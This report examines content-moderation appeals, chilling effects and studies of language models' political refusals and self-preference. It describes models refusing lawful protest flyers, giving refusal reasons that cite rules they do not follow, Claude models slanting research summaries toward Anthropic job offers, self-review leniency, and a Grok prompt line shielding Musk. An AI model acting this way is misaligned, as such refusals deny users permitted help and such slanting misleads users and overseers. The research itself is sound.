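Meta publishes how much content it restores, but it warned in 2022 that this is not a count of its mistakes. For example, it may correctly remove posts that link to a malicious site, then correctly restore them once the site is safe. One person's successful appeal can also bring back many copies of the same post, and Meta restores some posts before anyone appeals. Posts restored in one quarter may have been removed in the quarter before, so dividing a quarter's restorations by its removals does not give an error rate. Meta also said then that the figures leave out restored accounts,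 pages and groups.

A rise in successful appeals may even be good news. Meta must give people in the EU a text box for explaining their appeals by the end of March 2027. If more EU appeals succeed after that, the most likely reason is that reviewers can read explanations like the nurse's, that "drag" was a figure of speech, rather than that Meta's filters have got worse.

### An Iranian slogan

Figures from one political case show how posting changed after a successful appeal. Iranian protesters use the slogan "marg bar Khamenei", which literally means "death to Khamenei", the country's supreme leader at the time. It is often used to mean "down with Khamenei". Meta removed a post that contained the slogan, and the Oversight Board ruled that Meta had been wrong. Instagram posts with the phrase then rose by 29% across the same pages, groups and accounts, according to a summary of the Board's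 data by the blog Mr Branding (2025).

People who had avoided the slogan may have begun to use it, which would mean the ruling had reduced a chilling effect. But the count would also have gone up if people wrote the slogan as often as before and Meta stopped deleting it. Iran was going through large protests around that time, which could have made the slogan more common whatever Meta did. Meta could separate the first two explanations by counting posts when users submit them, including those it later removes.

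The case also differs from an ordinary appeal because the ruling affected how Meta treated everyone who used the phrase. If Meta restores only the nurse's post and leaves its filter unchanged, it will also remove the next post about wanting to "drag" a minister out of office. Few rulings in Europe seem to affect even the disputed post. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on cases from the three hate-speech organisations and knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out.

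### Whether the chance to appeal makes people speak

Consider again someone who gains 1 from posting and would lose 50 with her account, so that she posts only if she puts the risk of a penalty below 2%. Now give her an appeal. She expects a 50% chance of getting the account back, and even then the trouble and the lost time would cost her 10. Her expected penalty falls from 50 to

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30

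With the appeal available, she will post if she puts the risk below about 3.3%. At a perceived risk of 3%, the appeal lowers her expected loss from 1.5 to 0.9, so she posts when she would otherwise have stayed silent. Someone who puts the risk at 5% will still stay silent.

A 50% chance is close to the Centre's overturn rate for removed posts. The nurse might do better before a careful reviewer, because that rate includes people who did break the rules. But a favourable ruling restores nothing unless the platform follows it. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports on complaints to User Rights, a Berlin dispute body where Eder and Russo work. Complainants got what they wanted, through a ruling or because the platform gave in early, in 69% of cases against TikTok but fewer than 7% of those against Meta's platforms. With a 7% chance of success, the expected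 penalty falls only from 50 to about 47, and a person who puts the risk at 3% stays silent.

Users have better odds with the platform's own complaint procedure, since most of the large social platforms reversed between 30% and 46% of contested decisions. At a 30% reversal rate, the expected penalty is 38, so the person in the example would speak if she put the risk below 2.6%. This improvement helps only people who were already close to speaking.

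Delay weakens the effect further. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to issue a decision, and has since cut that by two weeks. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a European Parliament written question to the Commission, complains that proceedings often stayed undecided for more than 90 or 180 days. If an organiser loses her account just before a march, getting it back that late might leave her with a penalty of 45 instead of 10. Even with a 50% chance of a successful appeal, her expected penalty is then 47.5, and at a perceived risk of 3% she keeps quiet again.

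A columnist who criticises the same minister every month loses far less by waiting for an appeal than a protest organiser does, so appeals probably protect commentary better than protest. They may also work faster for prominent people. Meta restored the No Kings account in about 90 minutes, on a day when the suspension was making news, but a nurse with 200 followers can't expect press coverage.

People can't appeal the removal of posts they never wrote, so an overturn rate would not show that critics were posting less. Suppose fear of moderation made critics write half as many posts, without changing the kinds of posts they wrote or how likely they were to appeal a removal. The platform would mistakenly remove half as many of their posts and receive half as many appeals from them, so its overturn rate for critics would not change.

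Appeals can reassure people who have not posted only if those people have heard that appeals work. Few people will have a friend who has won a dispute before an outside body, because such disputes are rare. Maynard counted 14,989 of them in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that the platforms decided themselves.

News of overturned decisions may even make people more cautious. A reader who learns that an independent body overturned most of the decisions it reviewed might be reassured that appeals work, but she might also conclude that most moderation is wrong. If the news raised her estimate of the risk from 3% to 5%, her expected loss would be 1.5 even with the 50% appeal, and she would stay silent, although the appeal would have persuaded her to speak at her original estimate.

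Meta's new text box could help researchers find out which reaction is more common. Unless Meta extends it, people in Ireland will have it by April 2027 and people in Northern Ireland will not. Researchers could tell random samples in both places about their right to appeal and then track how often they criticise politicians. The effect would have to be fairly large to be detectable, since the text box matters only to people who know it exists and have something to say.

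## Whether language models treat criticism of some powerful actors differently

When a platform relies on a single language model, any bias the model has in favour of one powerful actor affects every post it judges. Published appeal statistics would not reveal this bias, because they don't show whom the disputed posts criticised.

Most researchers who have questioned models directly have asked them to write criticism or to evaluate a government or company, but neither task is moderation. A model might refuse to write a flyer against the health minister, rate the minister highly, and still correctly leave up a nurse's post demanding the minister's resignation.

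### Flyers and limericks about ten governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on governments. In March 2026, the Board's researchers sent seven prompts to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Two asked for criticism, one as a protest flyer and the other as a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether to support a leader, and two asked for material that justified or depicted violence.

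The prompts covered ten jurisdictions. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US have no such laws or hardly enforce them. Each prompt named one of four targets, which were a high office, a particular leader, a governing institution and the government as a whole. The researchers repeated every request five times:

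7 prompts × 10 jurisdictions × 4 targets × 10 models × 5 repetitions = 14,000 requests

After technical failures, 13,524 responses remained. All the requests came from an internet address in Australia, so the laws of the ten jurisdictions did not apply to the user.

The models refused to write critical flyers and limericks 14% of the time for the permissive jurisdictions and 34% of the time for the restrictive ones. A flyer that was neutral or flattering also counted as a refusal. These figures are averages, and refusal rates differed greatly between models.

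| Model | Refused, permissive | Refused, restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The other two models were Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini. Given the ten-model averages of 14% and 34%, these two must together have refused roughly 45% of requests about permissive jurisdictions and two-thirds of those about restrictive ones.

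Three of the ten models showed practically no gap between the two groups of jurisdictions, so a language model does not have to treat governments differently. Google's Gemini 3 Flash fulfilled every request, while its Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of those about restrictive jurisdictions, so knowing which company built a model is not enough to predict its behavior. GPT-5.2 treated the two groups almost alike, but it refused nearly a quarter of the requests for flyers and limericks in each.

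After adjusting for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets, the Oversight Board estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive jurisdictions, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.75 to 27. The interval is wide despite thousands of responses because the comparison includes only ten jurisdictions. More responses about Saudi Arabia, for example, would not show how models treat other restrictive states.

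### The Taiwan exception

Taiwan protects political speech, yet requests about it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten jurisdictions. Models refused about 24% of them on average, compared with 11% for the other four permissive jurisdictions (Chile, Japan, the UK and the US). Anthropic's models accounted for much of the difference. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other four, while Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% and 47.5% respectively.

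The published table of Taiwan results also gives Gemini 3 Flash a 25% refusal rate, although the Oversight Board states elsewhere that this model never refused. The figures would match the rest of the study if the Gemini and DeepSeek rows were swapped with each other, and the two GPT rows were too. The 25% would then belong to DeepSeek-V3, which refused fewer than 3% of requests about the other four places.

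Taiwan ranked fifth, so one of the restrictive jurisdictions must have drawn fewer refusals than Taiwan. It was probably Turkey, because Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer they were asked for against President Erdogan. A law against insulting leaders therefore does not fully predict what these models will write.

Claude Sonnet 4 refused four of the five requests for a flyer attacking Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, even though China's government would presumably welcome one. This result also doesn't fit the idea that the models were protecting Beijing. A general avoidance of diplomatically sensitive subjects explains it better than sympathy for one side.

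### The reasons models gave

Claude Sonnet 4 declined to write a flyer against Erdogan, claiming to follow a rule about political leaders: "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." But it wrote all five flyers against President Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro refused three of five requests about Xi Jinping, saying that it does not produce material attacking world leaders, but it produced every flyer about Trump.

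The Oversight Board warns that a model's account of its own refusal is not reliable evidence of the cause. A language model generates that explanation the same way it generates the rest of its answer, so the explanation may not match the process that led to the refusal. This weakens one argument for using language models as moderators, that they can give a reason for every decision. A notice that cites a rule the platform does not have would leave a user worse informed than a notice with no reason.

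The reasons a model gives for refusing might even frighten people. In one refusal about Xi, Llama 4 Maverick described criticism of government leaders as "sensitive or illegal in certain jurisdictions, including China". An Australian with no ties to China could read this as a reason to drop a lawful protest. A Chinese student in Brisbane with family in Shanghai may have good reason to worry, but she can weigh that danger herself. Nobody appears to have measured whether people who receive such a refusal give up on the flyer or write it themselves.

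### Opinions about the same governments

The gap disappeared when the researchers asked for opinions. Models declined to answer yes or no 41% of the time for both groups. When asked for violent material, they refused 94% of requests for permissive jurisdictions and 92% for restrictive ones.

The models' opinions did differ by type of government. Models were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments than restrictive ones, but also more likely to answer that there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive ones. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, never recommended supporting a restrictive government, often citing human rights, but sometimes advised against protesting. Models answered that there was no good reason to protest 232 times for restrictive jurisdictions and 145 times for permissive ones. Their reasoning mentioned risk in 57% of the restrictive cases and 12% of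 the permissive ones. Much of the apparent favour toward repressive governments may therefore be concern for the protester's safety.

The clearest sign in the Oversight Board's results of a model favouring the government of its developer's country comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. DeepSeek-V3 answered all 60 opinion questions about China, every time in the government's favour. DeepSeek-R1 favoured the government in 84% of its 56 answers about China but in only 2% of its 56 answers about Turkey, whose government also punishes critics.

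### Possible causes

The Oversight Board could not determine why the models refused. Nicolas Suzor, a Board member who helped lead the research, thinks poor checking by companies could explain many of the effects without deliberate censorship (Suzor, in *An Export We Don't Want*).

Propaganda in the training data is one possible source of such differences. *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a study in *Nature* that found more than three million documents relevant to this question in the Chinese-language part of a public training dataset. After further training on just 6,400 examples of news scripted by the Chinese state, Meta's Llama 2 gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time. Commercial models also usually answered more favourably about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, 88% of the time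 for Claude Opus and 84% for GPT-4o.

Testing a model only in English could therefore miss a bias that affects people who write in Chinese. The *Nature* team found a similar pattern across 37 countries. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the country more favourably in its main language than in English. Tang (2026) reports in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* that the researchers found no evidence that governments had intended to influence the chatbots.

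Propaganda explains flattering opinions better than refusals. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every request for a flyer against Xi, but only one of its 31 yes-or-no answers about China favoured the government. If it had learned the Chinese government's views, it should have defended Xi when asked for an opinion. Its behaviour looks more like caution about political action, which developers could have accidentally taught it while training it to avoid harm. The models were also generally more willing to write limericks than protest flyers, which would fit this explanation.

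Meta declined to comment to Osmonbekov, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond. Tang reported that the companies the Associated Press contacted did not immediately reply.

*Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) contrasts these results with a policy the US Federal Trade Commission had proposed against companies secretly training models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. All but one of the Commission's examples were hypothetical, whereas the Board had data. Calvert is right that the data deserve more attention than the hypotheticals, but the results don't justify calling the refusals censorship. A user who cannot get a flyer from Claude Sonnet 4 can write one herself or ask Grok 4 Fast. She has fewer alternatives when the platform her readers use removes the flyer.

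The results also date quickly, because the Oversight Board tested particular versions of the models and the companies have since released newer ones. The Meta model in the study was Llama 4 Maverick, not Muse Spark, which Meta has told staff to use for moderation. The Board tested in English, with only two prompts for critical material. It reached the models through cloud services with the optional safety filters switched off, so the tests did not reproduce what people experience in a chatbot.

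### Ratings of world leaders

*Do language models favor their home countries?*, an earlier audit published in 2025, tested for home-country bias more directly. Researchers asked models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, xAI and the French company Mistral to rate six world leaders on a five-point scale for the economy, international relations, human rights and the environment. The number of surveys ranged from 1,200 for DeepSeek to 10,000 for Mistral.

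DeepSeek rated Xi higher than the other three models did, especially in the simplified Chinese script used on the mainland. But it rated France's president, Emmanuel Macron, higher than Xi, and rated Xi slightly below neutral on human rights. Mistral rated Macron no higher than the other models did. The two American models rated Trump negatively, and xAI's Grok rated Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, highly, contrary to the stated views of xAI's owner, Elon Musk.

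The audit found home favouritism in only one of four models, and only in comparison with the others, so it is not automatic. The large samples make each model's average very precise, but four models are still a small sample of companies.

The researchers also tested whether rating a leader more highly made a model more likely to accept false claims. GPT and DeepSeek agreed more with false stories glorifying a leader when they rated that leader more favourably. GPT agreed much less often with false attacks, and DeepSeek suppressed those about Xi and Macron. If a platform used such a model to judge misinformation, false praise of a leader might stay up more often than false criticism. The audit did not test removals, so this is a guess.

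### Associations with the developer's name

Researchers have also looked for own-developer bias, a model's tendency to treat the company that made it better than comparable companies, in several ways.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports on about 20,000 queries in five studies. In most of them, a model received a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and had to write one of two names after each. If GPT-4o wrote "GPT" after "love" and "Gemini" after "hate", the pairing counted as self-preference. A model without a preference would make such pairings about half the time.

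On the companies' public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured their own names in 87% to 98% of pairings. When Lehr and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-4o through the programming interface for software developers, the preference disappeared, with scores of 51% and 53%. They suspected that the model had no information about its identity there, because the website adds a hidden instruction identifying it as ChatGPT and the programming interface does not.

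They tested this by assigning the model an identity. GPT-4o again favoured its own name when told it was ChatGPT, but when told it was a rival, it favoured the rival almost every time. The preference even followed the name of an invented model, Kingo. Preferences for the companies behind the models reversed in a similar way.

| Share of pairings that favour the true developer | Correct identity | Rival's identity |
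|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: OpenAI over Google | 98% | 10% |
| GPT-4o: OpenAI over Anthropic | 91% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Google over OpenAI | 85% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Google over Anthropic | 74% | 13% |

The effect was weaker for chief executives. GPT-4o still preferred Google's Sundar Pichai to OpenAI's Sam Altman when it was identified as ChatGPT, though less strongly than when it was identified as a rival's model.

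The experimenters changed only the identity, so these results are good evidence that identity caused the preference, but weaker evidence of how strong the preference is. Because the task forces a choice between two names, a slight but consistent leaning can produce a score near 100%. Lehr and colleagues note that GPT-4o links men with male-dominated jobs on this task but does not systematically favour men when it selects candidates for those jobs.

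The last study tested the models on practical decisions. They rated the safety of a medical chatbot, a security product built on one of the models, and a job applicant who had praised one AI model and dismissed another. In 20 of 24 comparisons, the models gave higher ratings to the option that matched their assigned identity. Three showed no significant preference, and one showed the opposite preference.

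The differences in ratings were small, however. When given its correct identity, no model favoured its own side by more than a quarter of a point on the rating scale. Some of these gaps are large by standard statistical measures, but mainly because each model's ratings varied little. A quarter of a point would seldom change who gets a job unless two applicants were almost level.

### Advice that involves the developer

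*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* might suggest that a platform could leave the model's identity out of its instructions as a simple precaution, but newer models may still identify themselves. In *Value Leakage* (2026), some Claude models wrote in their reasoning that they worked for Anthropic, although nothing in the published question identified them.

That question was about the chance that the AI bubble would burst within five years. The user mentioned a possible investment in an AI company, and the researchers varied the company's name. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic. GPT models were neutral, and Gemini was slightly more pessimistic when the company was Google.

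The company's name might legitimately matter here, since a model could take the question to be about that investment. This explanation is less plausible for a second task. The user relayed a tweet by Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, that tagged an AI company at the end, and asked how likely any company was to reach human-level AI with such models. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were again more optimistic when the tweet tagged Anthropic, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was less optimistic when it tagged Google.

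In a third task, a user had a job offer that paid more but sounded less interesting, and asked only for relevant research papers with short summaries. A separate model then scored each summary from 0 (stay in the current job) to 100 (leave). Every Claude model tested presented the research as more favourable to leaving when the offer came from Anthropic than when Anthropic was the current employer. OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and Gemini showed a slight bias against Google.

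The bias worked partly through the choice of papers. When Anthropic was making the offer, 50% of Claude Fable 5's answers cited a study of how employees can make dull jobs more meaningful, compared with 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. Fable 5 also summarised the study more favourably to leaving, with an average score of 60 instead of 53. A reader could check every citation and find nothing false, because the bias shows only when someone compares many answers. Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in about 55% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, while most other models did so less than 1% of the time.

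*Value Leakage* is not a fair ranking of companies. It developed most of its tasks by trying them on Claude models first, so the final set was more likely to show value leakage in Claude. It also used only three wordings each for the bubble and tweet questions, too few to tell how much the results depend on phrasing.

The order differs in other studies. Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank AI products for tasks such as coding and mathematics, then compared the rankings with benchmark performance. On average, models placed their own company's products 0.2 positions too high, equivalent to one place in every five rankings. OpenAI's models, which were neutral about the AI bubble, favored their own company's products the most.

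The bias can also be confined to a single product. According to *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of answers when asked to recommend an AI assistant, while other companies' models did so in 15%. But Google's models recommended Google's search engine and Chrome browser less often than other companies' models did. A model that favours itself may therefore not favour the rest of its maker's business, and a post attacking Instagram might not trigger a Meta model's bias towards itself.

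### Judging work that carries the developer's label

Grading is closer to moderation than career advice is, because the model has to judge a text against a standard. The results are mixed and include a clear null result.

*The Quiet Bundling* tested two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The agents graded 25 pieces of code of varying quality, randomly attributed to Claude, Codex, a human or nobody. Neither agent gave meaningfully higher grades to code attributed to its own company.

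The same agents strongly favoured their own companies' tools. Claude Code chose Anthropic's software more than 80% of the time when asked to write a program that needed an AI model, and Codex chose OpenAI's essentially every time. When asked to design a system for judging matters such as election certification, both nearly always made their own model the judge if the prompt didn't list alternatives.

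For Claude, much of this preference came from the software around the model. When the prompt recommended a competitor as judge, Claude Code still appointed Claude 92% of the time, while the same model did so only 7% of the time through the plain API. Testing a model alone could therefore miss a bias in the product built on it, and testing a moderation model without the platform's instructions could miss a bias in the same way.

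*Value Leakage* found some favouritism in grading. Its researchers had one model write four answers to each question, labelled them at random as the work of four different models, and asked an agent to pick the best. An unbiased agent would choose each label 25% of the time. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code chose the answer labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and the one labelled GPT-4o in 26%. Codex favoured the GPT-4o label on general questions but not on proofs.

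The different designs of the two studies may explain their different results. In the study that found no effect, the pieces of code varied a lot in quality, so a label was less likely to matter. In the other, a single model had written all four answers, so a small preference could decide between them. If so, bias in moderation would probably affect mainly borderline posts.

Reviewers can also favour their own work for reasons unrelated to loyalty. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports 21,800 code reviews by ten models. Three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own faulty programs but 37% to 52% of those by other models. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own faulty programs and 75% of the others'. Four of the ten reviewers showed little or no difference.

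A model that misunderstood a task when writing a program may misunderstand it again when reviewing the program. This would matter for appeals even if the model had no bias toward a company. If a model reviewed its own removals, it might misread the word "drag" again and uphold the mistake.

Stylistic preferences can also be mistaken for loyalty. *Style, Not Self* (2026) found that when only one of two programs came with written documentation, Claude chose the documented one 84% of the time. Because Claude tends to document its own code, this can look like self-preference. After the researchers removed such surface differences, no model showed a statistically significant preference for its own code. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) cites one study in which controlling for the evaluator's quality removed about half of previously reported self-preference, and another that found no model favouring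 its own family when judging compliance. Judging compliance is probably the closest of these tasks to moderation, but it involves other models' answers rather than users' criticism of a company.

### Posts that attack the model's developer

No published study appears to have tested whether a language model moderates posts attacking its own developer differently from the same posts about another company. Researchers could check this directly with a paired-name test, giving the model the same post twice with only the target's name changed and comparing its decisions. *Value Leakage* and *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* applied the same principle to advice and ratings. The Oversight Board compared requests about different governments, but it did not ask the models to rule on a user's post.

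Without direct evidence, it is unclear whether moderation models treat criticism of some powerful actors differently. A moderation model has a narrower task than a career adviser, because it must decide whether a post breaks a written policy. In the grading task, an instruction to read only the questions and answers removed the bias in both agents. But a moderation model cannot always ignore who is being criticized, since harassment rules may depend on whether the target is a private person, a public official or a company.

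A model's tendency to refuse requests also does not reliably predict what it would remove. Claude Sonnet 4 may decline to write a flyer against Xi because writing it would mean taking part in a protest, and that reason might not apply to leaving up someone else's flyer. Or it might treat the flyer as a danger to its author and remove it. A model would not necessarily favor its maker, either. Gemini leaned slightly against Google in several tasks, so it could conceivably be more lenient toward attacks on Google than on OpenAI.

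Even a very small bias could matter because moderation depends on a threshold. Suppose a platform removes posts that a model scores at 0.95 or higher, and users write 100,000 permitted posts attacking the company that built the model. Without bias, the platform wrongly removes 100 of these posts, and another 150 score between 0.93 and 0.95. If the model adds 0.02 to the score of every post that attacks its developer, the platform removes those 150 as well. Wrongful removals rise from 100 to 250, but the decision changes for only 0.15% of the posts, so an audit of a few hundred typical critical posts would probably miss the bias.

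The question is most pressing for Meta, but there is the least evidence about it because the main studies of models' bias toward their own developers tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Those studies do not show how Meta's Muse Spark would judge a post that accuses Meta of silencing its critics.

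## How a moderation model should treat criticism of its own developer

Even if Muse Spark were perfectly neutral about Meta, people who criticise Meta on Facebook would have reason to doubt its neutrality, because Meta writes the rules, builds the model and is the target of the criticism. A good rule for such posts should therefore prevent unfair removals and give critics, who cannot inspect the model, some reason to believe that the rule works.

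### Who owns the model and who is the target

The conflict of interest is greatest when a platform's own model judges posts about the platform. If Meta wanted fewer attacks on itself, it could change the model's training data, its instructions, the threshold for removal or the written policy, and outsiders would see only the change in policy. A bias could also develop unintentionally. Meta's employees are more likely to notice a nasty post about Meta than one about a supermarket, and if they report more of the posts about Meta, the model's training data may contain more such posts labelled as violations.

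The problem is milder when a platform uses another company's model. While Meta moderated with Google's Gemini, Meta had no obvious reason to protect Google from criticism. But Meta could not inspect how Google had trained Gemini, and it would probably not have noticed a slight bias in Google's favour unless it looked for one. A platform can remedy this fairly easily by sending posts about its supplier to a different supplier's model.

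Criticism sometimes targets the platform's owner, an executive or a political ally rather than the company. A model's preference for its maker may not extend to these people, and Lehr and colleagues found a weaker effect for chief executives than for companies. Employees, however, may worry more about annoying the owner than about the company's reputation. Deciding whom a special rule should cover is also hard, since an owner's political allies can change with every election. People also need some protections that companies don't, because an executive has a home address and may have children.

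### The line in Grok's instructions

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found a new line in its system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before a conversation starts. The line instructed Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had added the line without asking anyone for confirmation. He said xAI removed it as soon as users pointed it out, and that Musk played no part.

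The line was among Grok's search instructions, according to The Decoder (2025), so it limited the sources Grok could use in an answer. It did not remove posts from X, Musk's social network. xAI's training also does not seem to have made Grok favor Musk, since Grok wrote in reply to Nolan that Musk "amplifies disinformation".

The episode is still relevant to moderation because a single sentence in the prompt was enough to introduce the bias. An auditor who tested the model without its prompt would have found nothing wrong. Users caught the change because xAI let them read the prompt, and Babuschkin cited this as a sign that the system was working. Facebook's users cannot read the instructions Meta gives its moderation models. Babuschkin's account may well be true, but it also means that one employee could shield the owner from criticism without anyone else's approval.

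### Four platforms and one trailer

In September 2026, the distributor of *Musk*, Alex Gibney's documentary criticizing Elon Musk, tried to buy advertisements for it. By 25 September, YouTube, Meta, TikTok and X had refused, according to Bahr's *Alex Gibney’s ‘Musk’ has already gotten under Elon Musk’s skin* (2026). The Hollywood Reporter published the story that day, and Meta and YouTube reversed their decisions the next day.

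Meta said, "This was an error and we're restoring the ads" (quoted in Murphy, *YouTube, Meta Restore Ads for 'Musk' Documentary*, 2026). YouTube said that its system had "temporarily restricted" the advertisement and that a review had cleared it. The trailer had always been available on YouTube as an ordinary video. According to The A.V. Club's *Now that they think about it, Meta and YouTube actually will take* (2026), Meta had rejected an appeal before the press took an interest. If so, Meta's appeals process had failed to correct what the company later called an error.

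TikTok tightened its restrictions before lifting them. On 16 October, as the film expanded from four cinemas to about 472, TikTok banned the distributor's advertising account. It attributed the ban to "political content that goes against its policy", according to Chen's *TikTok reportedly bans ads for Musk documentary before its wider US release* (2026). Two days later, it restored the account and called the restriction an error, but did not explain what had gone wrong.

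TikTok does not accept paid advertisements that refer to candidates, officials or elections. This rule could explain why it rejected the trailer, which reportedly includes footage of a 2024 Trump rally. But the rule does not explain why one rejected trailer led to a permanent ban on the account, as Novaknown's *TikTok's 'Error' Lasted Exactly One Musk Opening Weekend* (2026) points out.

X kept refusing the advertisements. It had not commented on its decision when Meta and YouTube reversed theirs, according to The A.V. Club.

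X has the clearest conflict of interest, since Musk controls it. But Meta and YouTube, which Musk doesn't own, also refused the trailer at first, so an ordinary filter for political advertising could have caused X's refusal too. It is more suspicious that X kept its decision after the others had reviewed theirs. Although X refused to run the ad, it did not silence Gibney, who regularly posts about the film there. In *The Battle to Expose Elon* (Passantino, 2026), Gibney also says that influencers' posts on X perform far worse when they mention the film, but low view counts alone cannot establish that X demoted them.

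Suspicion of TikTok centres on Larry Ellison, a friend of Musk's whose company Oracle owns 15% of TikTok's American joint venture. He appears in the film offering billions toward Musk's purchase of Twitter. The South Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *머스크 비판 영화에 SNS 광고 차단⋯틱톡은 "오류" 해명*, reported no confirmed evidence that Ellison or Musk had anything to do with the ban. The joint venture controls content moderation, but advertising stayed with the part of TikTok still tied to its Chinese parent, ByteDance.

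Gibney says that TikTok accepted advertisements for *Melania*, Amazon's film about the president's wife. The two advertising campaigns differed in much more than a name, so a critical film about another billionaire, with a campaign rally in its trailer, would make a better comparison.

### What developers have published

Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which the company uses to train its general-access Claude models, Claude should take into account the legal, financial and reputational harm that its own behaviour could do to Anthropic. Beyond that, Anthropic's interests "should not receive any special weight" when Claude gives information, advice or help. If Claude would help a journalist with a critical story about another company, it should help just as much with one about Anthropic.

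OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, addresses criticism of OpenAI less directly. Its September 2025 version forbids models to pursue "revenue or upsell for OpenAI" as an end in itself. It also asks models to take an objective point of view, which would presumably cover questions about OpenAI.

Both documents are mainly about an assistant that carries out tasks for people. Their general principles would still be relevant if a platform used Claude or GPT as a moderator, but neither document has a specific rule for deciding whether a stranger's post about the developer may stay up. Anthropic's exception for reputational harm is awkward to apply to moderation. If Claude leaves up a post that accuses Anthropic of fraud, the sensible reading is that any damage comes from the post's author and not from Claude's behaviour, but a model might not apply the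 exception that way. The constitution also does not fully cover specialised models, so it might not apply to a version of Claude built for moderation.

xAI published a narrower rule in July 2025. When people asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it had sometimes looked up what Musk or xAI thought and aligned itself with them, as The Decoder reported. The company added a line to the prompt requiring Grok's answers to come from independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". The programmer Simon Willison linked to the change on GitHub, a site where anyone could read it. The rule covers conversation only. A moderation model could ignore all of Musk's opinions and still judge posts about him more strictly than posts about anyone else.

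Meta does not appear to have published an equivalent rule for Muse Spark. A written rule would not be enough anyway. Claude Fable 5 came out months after the constitution but still presented research in a way that favoured a job offer from Anthropic.

### Four possible rules

**The model could treat its developer like any other company.** Meta's model, for example, would make the same decision about a post on Meta as about an otherwise identical post on a comparable company. Nobody has to decide how much extra tolerance Meta's critics deserve, and an auditor can check compliance by changing the company's name in a post and comparing the decisions. This rule is also the closest of the four to what Anthropic asks of Claude.

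But a model that treats criticism of every company equally can still discourage it. If a platform wrongly removes 10% of harsh posts about every company, its own critics are treated no worse than others, but they still have good reason to keep quiet. The platform also writes the policy that the model applies. A ban on "coordinated attacks on businesses" would apply to all businesses, but it would most benefit those that attract a lot of organised criticism, such as large platforms.

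**Lean toward leaving the criticism up.** The argument for leniency is that wrongly removing criticism of the platform does more harm than other mistakes, because it also gives people a reason to distrust the judge. Let H be the harm from leaving up a post that breaks the rules, W the harm from removing one that doesn't, and p the probability that this post breaks them. Removal does less expected harm than leaving the post up only if

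p × H > (1 − p) × W, or p > W / (W + H)

If W is 19 times H, the platform should remove a post only when p is above 0.95. If W is twice as large for criticism of the platform, the threshold rises to about 0.974. If the model scores posts attacking its developer 0.02 too high but is otherwise accurate, the higher threshold would slightly more than cancel that bias.

A higher threshold for removing criticism of the developer may harm other people. Employees could receive more abuse, and users could see more false claims about a service they rely on. Spammers who learned that mentioning Meta made removal less likely would start to mention it. A platform can limit these problems by applying the higher threshold only to opinions and to claims about the company's conduct.

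People generally accept that nobody should be the judge in their own case, so an outside reviewer should decide whether to remove posts about the model's developer. The platform's model could still flag them. The workload may be manageable. If a model flagged 1,000 such posts a day and each took five minutes to review, the work would take about 83 hours a day. That would require ten or eleven full-time reviewers, and Meta could afford several times that many.

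A harder problem is that the platform's own software would have to identify which posts concern the platform. If it removed an attack on Meta as spam without identifying the subject, the outside reviewers would never see the post. To catch such cases, they would need a random sample of other removals. Reviewers may also lack independence or power, since Meta funds the Oversight Board, and Europe's outside dispute bodies cannot force a platform to follow their decisions. Another company's model could review posts quickly and cheaply, but a rival's model might be biased too.

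**The company could curate as it likes if it says so.** A newspaper doesn't have to print attacks on its owner, and *Moody v. NetChoice* suggests that a platform has much the same freedom. Disclosure would also reduce uncertainty, because someone who reads "we do not host criticism of this company" knows that she has to publish it elsewhere. Strictly speaking, chilling means deterring people from permitted speech, so a ban on her criticism would not count, but readers on that platform would still lose the criticism.

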